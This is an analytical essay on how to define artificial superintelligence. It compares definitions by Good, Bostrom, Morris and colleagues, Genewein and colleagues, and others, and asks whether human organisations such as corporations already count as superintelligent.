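# Defining artificial superintelligence by comparison with human organisations and with universal AI

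## What a definition of superintelligence has to settle

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that surpasses humans across virtually all domains. Researchers rank it above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly as capable as a single human, and rank AGI above narrow AI, which does one or a few things well. They agree on little else. The human yardstick could be a person picked at random, the best living specialist or a company of fifty thousand engineers, and a machine might beat the random person years before it beat the company. Writers also differ over which tasks to compare and how large the machine's lead must be.

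### From the cleverest individual to the large organisation

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave an early and influential definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", so the comparison is with a single person, the cleverest one. He also used a person to value the machine. Another author had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good thought it might not be extravagant to value the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much.

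Good argued from this definition that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. This inference depends on the word "all", since a machine that excelled at everything except engineering would not start the process. Even with that word, the definition may be too weak to support the inference, because teams design large computers, and a machine that outdoes the cleverest member of a team may still fall short of the whole team.

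Three years earlier, Good had come close to this difficulty when he considered groups of machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that machines that communicate with one another could act as a single machine, and would have an advantage over human committees, which depend on slow speech. If the communication were tight enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. But then a comparison between "the machine" and "a man" has no fixed meaning, because "the machine" may be a group of machines, and it is hard to see why it should not be compared with a group of people.

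Most later definitions compare superintelligence with individual humans, or do not specify whether they mean individuals or groups. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), refers only to "humans". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) uses the best human brains as the comparison. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) requires only that ASI surpass "human beings in virtually all domains", without specifying which human beings or by how much. It adds that such a system can potentially set its own goals, but this concerns autonomy rather than ability, since a system could outperform everyone at everything while working only on goals that people gave it.

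Writers often use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* points out, and projections such as the scenario *AI 2027* sometimes rest on vague definitions as a result. To avoid this, the paper reserves "ultraintelligence" for AI that surpasses all human intelligence and can also improve its own architecture. Good, however, argued that self-improvement would be a consequence of ultraintelligence. If it is part of the definition, the claim that an ultraintelligent machine could improve itself becomes true by definition and no longer predicts anything.

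### Three points on one scale

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares superintelligence with whole human organisations rather than with individuals. Google DeepMind researchers released the report in June 2026 and revised it in November. In 2007, two of its authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed the formal measure of intelligence that the report draws on. The report describes three points on a scale.

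The lowest is AGI, which the paper defines as doing most cognitive tasks as well as the median person at each task. Current models already exceed people in many respects and mainly lack generality, so the paper predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman at many things from the start.

The authors deliberately set a high bar for ASI, which must exceed what large collectives of human experts can do in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. A single ASI may consist of millions of copies of a program working in parallel, as today's language models do, so comparing it with a large group avoids Good's old puzzle of where an individual ends and a collective begins. The authors specify the group's size, time and tools separately.

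Universal AI is at the far end. It is the theoretical limit of machine intelligence, an agent that does better on average, over all computable tasks, than any other agent could. Hutter's formal definition of this agent is called AIXI. Nobody can build it, because no computer program can do what the definition requires. Programs can only approximate it from below. On this account, a series of increasingly powerful ASIs would do that.

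The paper uses "AGI" and "ASI" informally and leaves detailed discussion of which humans and which tasks out of scope. Its remarks on the three definitions limit the human experts to technology available in 2010, because better tools make people more capable and the standard of comparison would otherwise change.

Genewein and colleagues exclude two of Google DeepMind's own best-known systems from their definition because each is superhuman in only one domain. AlphaGo plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can unaided. AlphaGo would still be excluded however much it improved at Go. A definition of ASI therefore needs a measure of breadth as well as a measure of performance, and most of the difficulty lies in combining the two.

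### Agents, environments and computable tasks

Universal AI is the only point on the scale defined without reference to humans. Understanding it requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how systems learn from reward. When a program plays Go, for example, the program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment, namely the board, the rules and the opponent. At each turn, the agent takes an action by placing a stone. The environment then returns an observation, which is the position after the opponent's reply, and a reward, which is a single number, such as 1 at the moment of winning and 0 at all other times. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what has happened so far. Two Go programs of different strength are two policies in the same environment.

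Genewein and colleagues treat the reward as part of the environment, so each environment is also a task. If a board game keeps the same board and opponent but rewards the loser, it becomes a new environment, in which a champion's policy earns no reward. Environments do not have to resemble games. They may contain other people and machines, their rules may change over time, and the reward may depend on cooperation.

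A task is computable if some program, given unlimited time and memory, could work out how the environment responds and what reward it gives at each step. This class is enormous, and the tasks outside it are unusual. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, so a quiz that rewarded correct answers to that question about any program would not be a computable task. Ordinary work seems to fall inside the class, assuming that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. Most researchers accept this conjecture, though the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can simulate. If the conjecture holds, the computable tasks include everything that a person or company might attempt in the physical world, provided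 that a computable rule scores the outcome.

The best policy may still be uncomputable. An agent that starts out not knowing which environment it is in has to weigh all of the infinitely many possible environments. AIXI does this perfectly by definition, so no machine can run it.

### Why the authors do without a threshold

The report leaves the terms AGI and ASI informal. Suppose that a single number, the Legg-Hutter score, summarised how much reward an agent earns on average over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Agents would then lie along a continuum with universal AI at the top, and any exact score at which AGI became ASI would be somewhat arbitrary. The report doesn't need an exact score, because its purpose is to discuss the technical routes from AGI to ASI. That requires only an intuitive description of each and a significant difference in score between them.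 *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, November 2026), a shorter essay, opens with this idea in a section titled "The continuum of general intelligence".

This is reasonable for mapping routes, but it is less help to someone who has to decide whether a particular system counts as superintelligent. The score is incomputable, so nobody can calculate where the median human or an expert collective falls on it, and Genewein and colleagues say they do not use it literally. Real systems also progress unevenly. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a system's abilities may be jagged, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, even if the ideal score would rise smoothly with computing power. A jagged system could raise its average for years by getting better at what it already did well, and still fail a definition that covers "virtually all tasks".

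Many people would also call some systems between the two lower points superintelligent. The paper says that a system that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks without exceeding them would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, though it would not meet the paper's definition of ASI. Legislators who attach duties to the word "superintelligence" and forecasters who predict when it will arrive have to decide whether such a system counts, though a researcher can leave it unclassified.

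### The choices every definition makes

Anyone who defines ASI has to say which humans the system must beat, under what conditions those humans work, on which tasks, by what margin, and how anyone would check the result. If a definition leaves one of these out, whoever applies it has to decide. The wordings discussed so far settle these questions very unevenly.

| Definition | Compared with | Conditions | Tasks | Margin |
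|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | Any individual, however clever | Not stated | All intellectual activities | "Far surpass" |
| *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, superintelligence | The best human brains | Not stated | Virtually all domains | Far exceed |
| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, ASI | Human beings | Not stated | Virtually all domains | Surpass |
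| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Large groups of experts | Group size, time and technology stated | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Reliably outperform |
| Genewein and colleagues, universal AI | Every possible agent | None needed | All computable tasks | Highest possible average |

The conditions of the comparison can matter as much as the choice of humans, which gets the most attention. Good expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual feats would come from people and machines working closely together. He recalled the mathematician M. H. A. Newman suggesting in 1946 that a colleague might use a computer as "rough paper". The humans in the comparison may therefore already be using computers. If they may use any tool at all, the standard that ASI has to meet rises with every advance in technology. Genewein and colleagues describe the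 absurd extreme, in which humans match ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task. A definition has to limit the tools the humans may use to rule this out.

As for tasks, "virtually all" allows an unspecified number of exceptions, and that number depends on how one divides up human activity. Suppose a system is excellent at everything except medicine. If medicine is one domain among a hundred, the system passes in 99 per cent of them. If each of forty medical specialties is a separate domain, the same system, with the same abilities, passes in about 71 per cent of the 139 domains.

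Margins raise a similar problem, because a machine can lead in quality, speed, cost or reliability. A machine that takes a week to produce a design that would take a large laboratory ten years has matched the laboratory on quality and beaten it about five-hundredfold on time. It is unclear whether that is enough to "far surpass" the laboratory. Good thought the distance from ordinary human ability to ultraintelligence might be short. He suggested that if a machine of ordinary attainments could exist at all, one at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent.

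None of the wordings in the table comes with a test, and the higher the bar, the harder a test is to devise. An examiner can compare a machine directly with one expert, but the performance of a large expert collective has to be estimated, because nobody can assemble a whole research field for a trial. Genewein and colleagues list measuring general intelligence above human level, with any finite set of tests, as an unsolved problem. A strong result can also mislead. Good observed that a chess program might beat a grandmaster merely by using an opening trap stored in its memory, which would be "a hollow victory". His remedy was to shuffle the pieces on the back row before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions and makes memorised openings useless while leaving the principles of chess intact.

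## Choosing the humans to compare against

Whether a system counts as superintelligent can depend on which humans it is compared with. A machine might be a better engineer than any living person and still design a worse airliner than Boeing, which would make it superintelligent compared with individuals but not with organisations. Some writers also use "AGI" for the level of ability that others call superintelligence.

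### The median person

The best-known scale of AI ability comes from *Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They grade a system by the share of people it outperforms. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. At the top, a "Superhuman" system "outperforms 100% of humans". They grade breadth separately, so a chess program can be Superhuman and narrow. They use the name ASI only for a system that is both Superhuman and general.

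Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the Competent level, but they describe it as median human ability and drop the word "skilled". That word matters because the median adult cannot read Finnish, prove a theorem or set a broken bone, so a machine that did all three badly would still outperform the median adult. Morris and colleagues avoid this by comparing the machine only with people who have the skill in question. For example, they would compare its English writing only with that of adults fluent in English.

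A median standard is sensible for AGI. An employer deciding whether a machine can do a job will compare it with the people who do that job now, and an examiner can find such people easily. The standard is also demanding, because hardly anyone is at or above the median at everything. If twenty abilities varied independently, only about one person in a million (0.5^20) would be at or above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is larger, but a system that is median at everything still has a broader range of abilities than most people.

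The physicist Anthony Aguirre doubts that "human level" means much. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* (2025), he points out that people differ enormously at any given kind of cognitive work, and that intelligence has many dimensions, which may not occur together in a machine as they do in a person. He still uses the average person as a marker for a grade he calls "human-competitive", and his examples are language models that were already in use. The median person is therefore too low a marker to serve as a standard for superintelligence.

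### The best specialist in each field

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses "the best human brains" in nearly every field, and he counted social skills and general wisdom among the fields as well as scientific creativity. He left open whether the intellect would be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

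In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaced "the best human brains" with "humans", so that a superintelligence only had to think much better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". Taken literally, this definition would include a machine that was far better than ordinary people but no better than specialists, though nothing in the book suggests that he meant to lower the standard.

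In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also compare the machine with individuals. They describe superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and of steering events towards a goal, except on problems where people leave little room for improvement. The definition needs an exception like this because a careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine could play it much better.

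This standard has the great advantage of using people who exist. A machine can play the world champion or sit the same examination as the best student, and nobody has to guess what a hypothetical team would have done. Percentiles are a poor substitute for the very best people, because the number of people ahead of the machine depends on the size of the field. At the 99th percentile, a machine has only three people ahead of it in a specialty with 300 members, but 10,000 in a profession with a million, and those 10,000 may include everyone who advances the field.

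No single person is the best in every field, so comparing a machine with the best human at each task means comparing it with many different people. Aguirre defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of the top experts, and he notes that no human has such an intelligence. It is what "large collections of top human experts would have if combined". He asks the reader to imagine the ten most capable people they know of merged into one person, who also speaks 100 languages and never tires. Most authors would call that a superintelligence, or nearly one, but Aguirre calls it AGI and reserves "superintelligence" for something "outperforming collective human expertise".

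"Combined" can mean two things. A machine may have every expert's skill, matching both the best cardiologist and the best statistician in their own fields. Or it may equal what the cardiologist, the statistician and a thousand colleagues could produce by working together for years. Aguirre's definition of full AGI requires only the skills, but his illustration comes close to requiring the joint work too. He imagines a full AGI in a research hospital that reads every new paper, suggests diagnoses, runs the clinical trials and draws up the staff rota, all at once and for several hospitals. A machine that can do that is already doing an organisation's work, and it is hard to see how far it falls short of a superintelligence.

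### An organisation, or everyone

Companies that build AI have tended to compare their future products with groups of people. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, describes superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They wrote that within ten years AI might surpass experts in most fields and match one of the largest companies of the time in "productive activity". The comparison with a company is about the quantity of work. A hundred thousand copies of a competent program could handle as many insurance claims as a large insurer without doing anything the insurer could not.

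Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* also covers quality. It describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which each copy of the model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, would work perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person, and could work alone or collaborate with millions of other copies. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls this "powerful AI" rather than superintelligence, but it would easily meet most of the definitions above.

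An organisation seems the right comparison for anyone interested in how AI will affect science or industry, since large groups design airliners and run drug trials. But an organisation can do worse than its members. A committee may play chess less well than its best player, which would make it a lower bar than the individual. Genewein and colleagues address this in a footnote, where they define "collective" as the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group".

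Let P(G, t) be how well a group G does at task t. The footnote in effect sets the bar for t at the largest value of P(G, t) over all groups up to some size limit, counting a single person as a group of one. If the best individual scores 95 at chess and the best committee of a thousand scores 80, the bar for chess is 95. Suppose that at designing an airliner the best individual scores 5, the best group of 5,000 scores 70, and a group of 50,000 scores 60 because meetings take up too much of its members' time. The bar for that task is 70. Raising the size limit can raise the bar but never lower it, because it only adds groups to choose from. The bar is also always at least as high as the best specialist's performance, since individuals are included.

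If the group has no size limit, the comparison is with the whole of humanity, which is roughly what Aguirre's "collective human expertise" means. If a machine can do what no arrangement of people could do, nobody can object that it was compared with the wrong people. In many fields, though, this standard may be little higher than that of a large organisation, because only a few thousand people alive could contribute to a problem in, say, algebraic geometry. All eight billion people would help most with work that splits into very many small pieces, such as transcribing every handwritten document in the world's archives.

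The definitions differ most plainly on machines in the middle of this range, such as a general system that beats every individual specialist by a wide margin but does worse than a large company on big projects.

| Definition | Who the machine must beat | Verdict on this system |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Every individual | ASI |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Superintelligence |
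| Yudkowsky and Soares | Any individual | Superintelligence |
| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | Collective human expertise | Full AGI |
| Genewein and colleagues | Large groups of experts | Above AGI, below ASI |

### Whether organisations are already superintelligent

If the standard for superintelligence is an individual human, companies and governments already seem to meet it, at least in part. This matters because many writers predict that something drastic will follow the arrival of superintelligence. If General Motors was a superintelligence in 1950, either the prediction is wrong or it depends on some property that General Motors lacked. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists this among its questions for further research. Do any human organisations have the traits that some researchers expect to set off a catastrophic intelligence explosion?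 If so, should we expect a catastrophe from them, and if not, what sets them apart from possible AIs?

In his 1998 paper, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence because they are not intellects and because they perform much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, he observed that you cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

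Bostrom does not explain what makes something an intellect. Having only one part cannot be the criterion, because his definition allows a superintelligence to be an ensemble of networked computers. His point about performance is stronger. A company can hold a conversation by sending a spokesperson, but the other party then gets the intelligence of one person, plus whatever the company prepared beforehand. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a branch of the retailer Target. An employee can react as quickly as anyone else would, but the organisation adds no thinking at that moment. Its managers did that thinking months earlier, when they worked out the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. Organisations therefore do badly at tasks that require combining the whole group's knowledge within seconds.

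### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*). Bostrom explains quality by the difference between humans and other animals. People solve an ape's problems faster and also solve problems that apes cannot solve at all.

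Each form suits different tasks. A collective is good at work that its members can divide up and do at the same time, and Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the resulting speedup. If a fraction p of a job divides perfectly among n workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, the group finishes 1/((1 − p) + p/n) times as fast as one worker. If 90 per cent of a project divides perfectly, ten thousand people finish it about 9.99 times as fast as one person, and no number of people could finish it more than ten times as fast. A single mind that ran ten thousand times as fast as one person would finish the project ten thousand times as fast.

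The guide concludes that a comparable speed superintelligence can do anything a collective can do, at least as well, because it can do the parts one after another. It considers one counterexample, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but replies that one fast mind could also vary its approach from hour to hour. This seems right about approaches but is less clear about knowledge, which the fast mind would first have to acquire, in some cases from experiments that take the same time however fast the experimenter thinks.

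Bostrom also held that any of the three forms could eventually build the others, so they have the same "indirect reach" even though their "direct reach" differs. A large enough collective of ordinary minds might, after some decades, design a quality superintelligence and give it the problems they could not solve.

Companies resemble collective superintelligence more than Bostrom's other two forms, as AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* explains, but they do not reach his threshold for it. He wrote that a present-day collective would have to be enhanced to a very great degree to qualify. The threshold is "indexed to the performance levels of the present", so it changes over time. He thought humanity today could count as "approaching superintelligence relative to a Pleistocene baseline".

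The 1998 paper and the 2014 book agree that companies are not superintelligent, but their reasons are hard to reconcile. The paper excluded companies because they were not intellects and were worse than individuals at many things. The book allowed that a collective could be superintelligent, but excluded companies because they did not vastly outperform existing companies and other collectives. A collective therefore has to meet a much higher standard than a single mind. Suppose the best individual scores 1 on some broad measure and the best existing organisation scores 100. A single machine that scored 50 would be a superintelligence because it greatly exceeded human performance, but a network of small programs that did exactly the same work and also scored 50 would not be a collective superintelligence.

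This is more awkward because Bostrom accepted that the parts of a collective may eventually form a single unified intellect if they become increasingly integrated. The network that scored 50 could then become a superintelligence by integrating its parts more closely, with no change in what it could do.

Still, there is a good reason for the higher bar. Bostrom wanted to know what would happen when something appeared that could outperform the world as it stood, which included its organisations. This reasoning equally supports measuring a single machine against organisations, as Genewein and colleagues do. Their definition applies one standard to every system, whether it is one mind or many.

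### The case that institutions are artificial intelligences

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, thinks that the usual comparison with an individual mind hides what machines have in common with bureaucracies and markets. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), he argues that people invented all three to process more information than one mind can handle. Each reduces reality to narrow inputs, such as bits in a computer, prices in a market and entries on a form in a bureaucracy, and then searches them for patterns. The results are hard to predict even for people who can see all the parts. He remarks that if we could predict what markets would do, we would not need them. His example of machine intelligence throughout is *deep learning*, the technique behind most recent AI, which is opaque in the same way.

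*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* similarly groups large models with markets and state bureaucracies, as systems that reorganise information so that people can coordinate on a large scale.

Danzig's comparison is useful for his purpose, which is to learn how societies might control AI. He suggests, for instance, that supervising a machine whose abilities change may be more like supervising a junior official, with probation and regular audits, than like certifying an engine once. The comparison does not show that a bureaucracy is superintelligent. Danzig treats intelligence as a loose cluster of attributes and does not rank systems by it, and he says that machines, bureaucracies and markets are all brittle, lack common sense and focus too narrowly on a few variables. A stock market is far better than any person at setting share prices but cannot write a letter, so the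 test that excludes AlphaGo from ASI also excludes the market.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit went further on whether a group can have a mind of its own. In *Group Agency* (2011), they count something as an agent if it represents how the world is, has goals, and acts on its representations to pursue them. They argue that some groups qualify, and that a group's views are not simply the majority view of its members on each question. Their best-known argument is about voting. Suppose a three-person board will fund a drug only if it works and is affordable.

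| | Does it work? | Is it affordable? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the board's members think the drug works, most think it is affordable, and most vote against funding it. Each member's views are consistent, but the majority views conflict. To have a coherent policy, the board has to overrule the majority on at least one question. It might vote only on whether the drug works and whether it is affordable, and then fund it, even though two of the three members reject that decision.

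List and Pettit's account weakens Bostrom's claim that companies are not intellects, because it gives a clear sense in which a group can have judgements of its own. It does not show that those judgements are good. The three-person board is an agent on this account, but it may well be less sensible than its most sensible member.

AI Impacts list several ways in which a group can outperform a person. Its members can share out the work, specialise, teach one another, catch one another's mistakes and average their estimates so that random errors cancel. A preliminary survey of the experiments mostly favours groups, though the tasks were small, such as puzzles and mazes. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organisations are intelligent because they have preferences and a great deal of power to achieve them. It also reports an objection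 from the AI safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who doubted that organisations should count, because they are not as versatile as human beings.

### The case against

Yudkowsky gives the most detailed opposing argument in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He separates tasks that many people can work on in parallel from tasks that they cannot. A Boeing airliner is far better than anything one Boeing engineer could design, so corporations are strongly superhuman at such work, but they are not at Go. A company the size of Microsoft in 2010 could have found its strongest player, but it would probably not have played much above that player's level, and it would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky also cites the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a world team that chose its moves by internet vote.

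The Go example is weaker than it looks because it only shows how a company would play at short notice. A company with several years to prepare can write a program to play for it, as DeepMind did. DeepMind was founded in 2010, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. If we say that AlphaGo was good at Go but DeepMind was not, it is unclear why Boeing should get credit for what its engineers design with computers. Whether organisations are superhuman at a task depends heavily on how long they have and which tools they may use.

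Speed and self-improvement are stronger objections. Adding people to a company does not make any of them think faster, so a company has no basic speed advantage over its own staff. It also cannot redesign its employees' brains, which make up most of its intelligence, and Yudkowsky notes that attempts to improve how a company thinks tend to produce more bureaucracy. An AI might be able to rewrite the processes it runs on. This capacity for self-improvement matters for predicting an intelligence explosion, but most definitions of superintelligence concern only what a system can already do.

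The psychiatrist Scott Alexander raised the objection about quality in a 2015 post, *Things That Are Not Superintelligences*. No number of chimpanzees, however well organised, could learn to write, and no team of ordinary eight-year-olds could beat a chess grandmaster. If the gap between a superintelligence and a person resembles the gap between a person and a chimpanzee, hiring more people will not close it. The argument works for problems that one mind has to grasp as a whole. Nobody knows how many important problems are like that, and people are badly placed to find out, because the clearest cases would be problems no human has ever understood. Human groups also keep written records that let each generation start where the last one stopped, an advantage chimpanzees largely lack.

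A commenter on the AI Impacts article proposes a stricter test, called instrumental efficiency. A system is efficient relative to you if you cannot find a better way for it to reach its goals. A grandmaster who sees a modern chess program make a strange move should conclude that the move is good. Nobody assumes the same about a company's strange decisions, and a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive whose mistakes had been obvious to outsiders for years. The commenter concludes that corporations are not superintelligences.

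The observation about share prices is fair, but the conclusion is too demanding. A system could outperform every human organisation at nearly everything and still occasionally make a mistake that a bystander would notice. As another commenter on the article replied, efficiency is also relative. For example, a company may be foolish by the standards of a whole market and still reliably outwit a single customer.

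Part of the quarrel is about danger. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that fears of superintelligent AI are fears of capitalism in disguise, because both pursue a single goal and ignore everything else that people value. Alexander answered in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations and future superintelligences are both "non-human optimizers" and will resemble each other in some ways, but argued that this is not evidence that superintelligences will never exist. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he pointed out, and nobody concludes that because stars are the real fusion plants, there will never be any others. Likewise, the fact that companies have so far been controllable is only weak evidence that people could control machines that might think thousands of times faster.

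On balance, companies are superhuman at large projects that people can divide up and take their time over, and at little else. That is too narrow to count as superintelligence under any definition that requires superhuman performance in virtually all domains. The definition by Genewein and colleagues compares a system with the best that any group of people could do. A company of people is one such group, so with the same tools and time, and within the same size limit, it can at most equal that standard.

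### What counts as one system

The machine side of the comparison has the same problem as the human side. A single ASI may be millions of copies of one program. Genewein and colleagues set a high threshold for ASI so that nobody has to decide whether the copies are one system or many.

Suppose the bar were the best individual engineer, and ten thousand copies of a merely competent model worked together to design an airliner that no individual could have designed. Counted as one system, the copies would far exceed the bar, but counted as ten thousand systems, none of them would come near it. If the bar is instead a large group of experts, the copies have to design a better airliner than Boeing's, which would be impressive however we counted them.

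Copies can also be treated as one system for reasons that do not apply to employees. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can copy a program together with its memory, so a thousand copies can start with identical experience. Copies can share what they learn at high bandwidth, and if they are alike enough they can pool the raw adjustments that training makes to them, whereas a company's staff have to explain things to one another in words. If Bostrom is right that closer integration turns a collective into a single intellect, copies of a model are much closer to being one than a company is.

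The high bar does not fully remove the problem. If copies count as one system, its ability depends on how many of them its owner can afford to run. The same model might fall short of a large laboratory when run as 100 copies but surpass it when run as 100,000, so "ASI" would describe a model together with its hardware. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, someone who could run 100 copies today could run 100,000 in three years. More copies would not be enough on their own, because a definition that covers virtually all tasks includes many that cannot be split up, and on those Amdahl's law limits copies as much as it limits people.

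Systems that differ from one another and have different owners are even harder to count. Genewein and colleagues imagine several forms that a society of advanced AIs could take. One is a vast collective of nearly identical parts that constantly share knowledge, which they liken to the Borg of *Star Trek*. Another is a shifting population of specialists that organise themselves through something like a market. The Borg is easy to think of as one system, but a market has no common goal and nobody in charge. If its members together outperformed every human organisation, it would be odd to say either that an ASI existed or that none did.

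Some researchers expect AI to become something like the market, with people inside it. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the picture of a "single, titanic mind" almost certainly wrong. If AI follows earlier evolutionary transitions, they expect the next intelligence to be "plural, social, and deeply entangled with its forebears", meaning us. They also deny that intelligence is a single quantity. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue similarly in an Antikythera essay with James Manyika, where they trace highly social transitions from the first multicellular organisms to human culture.

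The evolutionary analogy supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw from it. Biologists regard the origin of multicellular life as a major transition because cells that had lived separately became parts of a new individual. A human body contains tens of trillions of cells, and we count it as one person. An intelligence that began as a crowd of agents might likewise become what everyone would call a single system. Genewein and colleagues include large collectives of agents among their four routes to ASI, so they do not dispute that a society of machines could be superintelligent.

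The people in the society are the greater difficulty, because every definition in this section compares humans with a separate machine. Suppose that a hospital with 500 doctors and 50,000 software agents treats patients better than any hospital staffed by people alone. If the whole hospital counts as the system, it includes 500 of the experts it is supposed to beat. If only the agents count, someone has to work out what the agents would have achieved without the doctors, which the hospital's results do not show.

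## Fixing the size, time and tools of the human group

Genewein and colleagues avoid the mixed hospital's problem by comparing the machine with people who work without modern AI. An ASI must at least reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts. Each group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation, and spends ten years on a single problem using only the technology and "cultural artifacts" of 2010, such as textbooks. The ASI would also finish in much less time, perhaps a tenth or less.

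These figures are approximate. The report's closing summary mentions only "thousands" of experts and a period of "years". Still, each condition rules out one way of making the comparison too easy for one side.

### What each condition prevents

Requiring a large group prevents a machine from qualifying as superintelligent by outperforming only a small team. Twenty engineers cannot design an airliner, so a machine that outperforms them may not be able to design one either. The group also needs a maximum size, because without one the machine would have to outperform all of humanity.

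The group gets ten years so that the machine doesn't win merely because people are slow to start. Experts need time to recruit colleagues, learn an unfamiliar subject and build instruments, and a decade is long enough to train two successive cohorts of doctoral students. Without any limit, the group could hand the problem on to its successors, and the machine would be compared with all future science.

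Each group of experts works on only one problem, so it does not have to divide its effort. The machine has to win at virtually all tasks, against a new group each time. These groups can only be imaginary, because with 30,000 experts in each, a test of 1,000 tasks would need 30 million experts, and some fields have fewer than 30,000 in the world.

### The loophole and the year 2010

The 2010 cut-off stops the human standard from rising as tools improve, and AI is now one of those tools. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI produced solutions about 0.24 standard deviations better and individuals with AI produced solutions about 0.37 better, so one person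 with the assistant did at least as well as two people without it.

The standard would keep rising even if the best models stopped improving, because the same models would get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years, so a company of 30,000 experts in 2032 could buy help that no company can afford now. They call the result of these falling costs "cognitive industrialization", which Genewein also discusses in a section of his November essay.

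In the extreme case, the experts exploit a loophole by first building an ASI. If the group may use any tool it can build in the time available, its best result is at least as good as that of the best AI it could build. A machine could then beat the standard only if the group could not have built it, so by definition human engineers could not build a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues say that experts limited to the technology of 2010 could not build an ASI first.

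History supports them. In the ten years after 2010, the world's computing industry, which employed far more than 30,000 people, got as far as GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent text but made elementary mistakes.

The 2010 technology cut-off can be read in two ways. If it is an upper limit, the experts may not use anything newer, even if they invent it themselves. That would be absurd for a task such as designing a better battery, which usually takes several generations of prototypes. If it is only a starting point, they may build new tools, including narrow AI. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics cards of a model that went on sale in November 2010. Three people built it, so a large group that started in November 2010 with the task of recognising objects in photographs could have built something like it within two years.

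The starting-point reading seems more natural, and it makes the standard much harder to meet for tasks that suit a specialised program. A machine that was better at Go than any person would not necessarily beat the expert collective, because the collective would have time to write its own AlphaGo, as DeepMind did. The cut-off therefore closes the loophole only partly for narrow AI, although it does close it for general AI.

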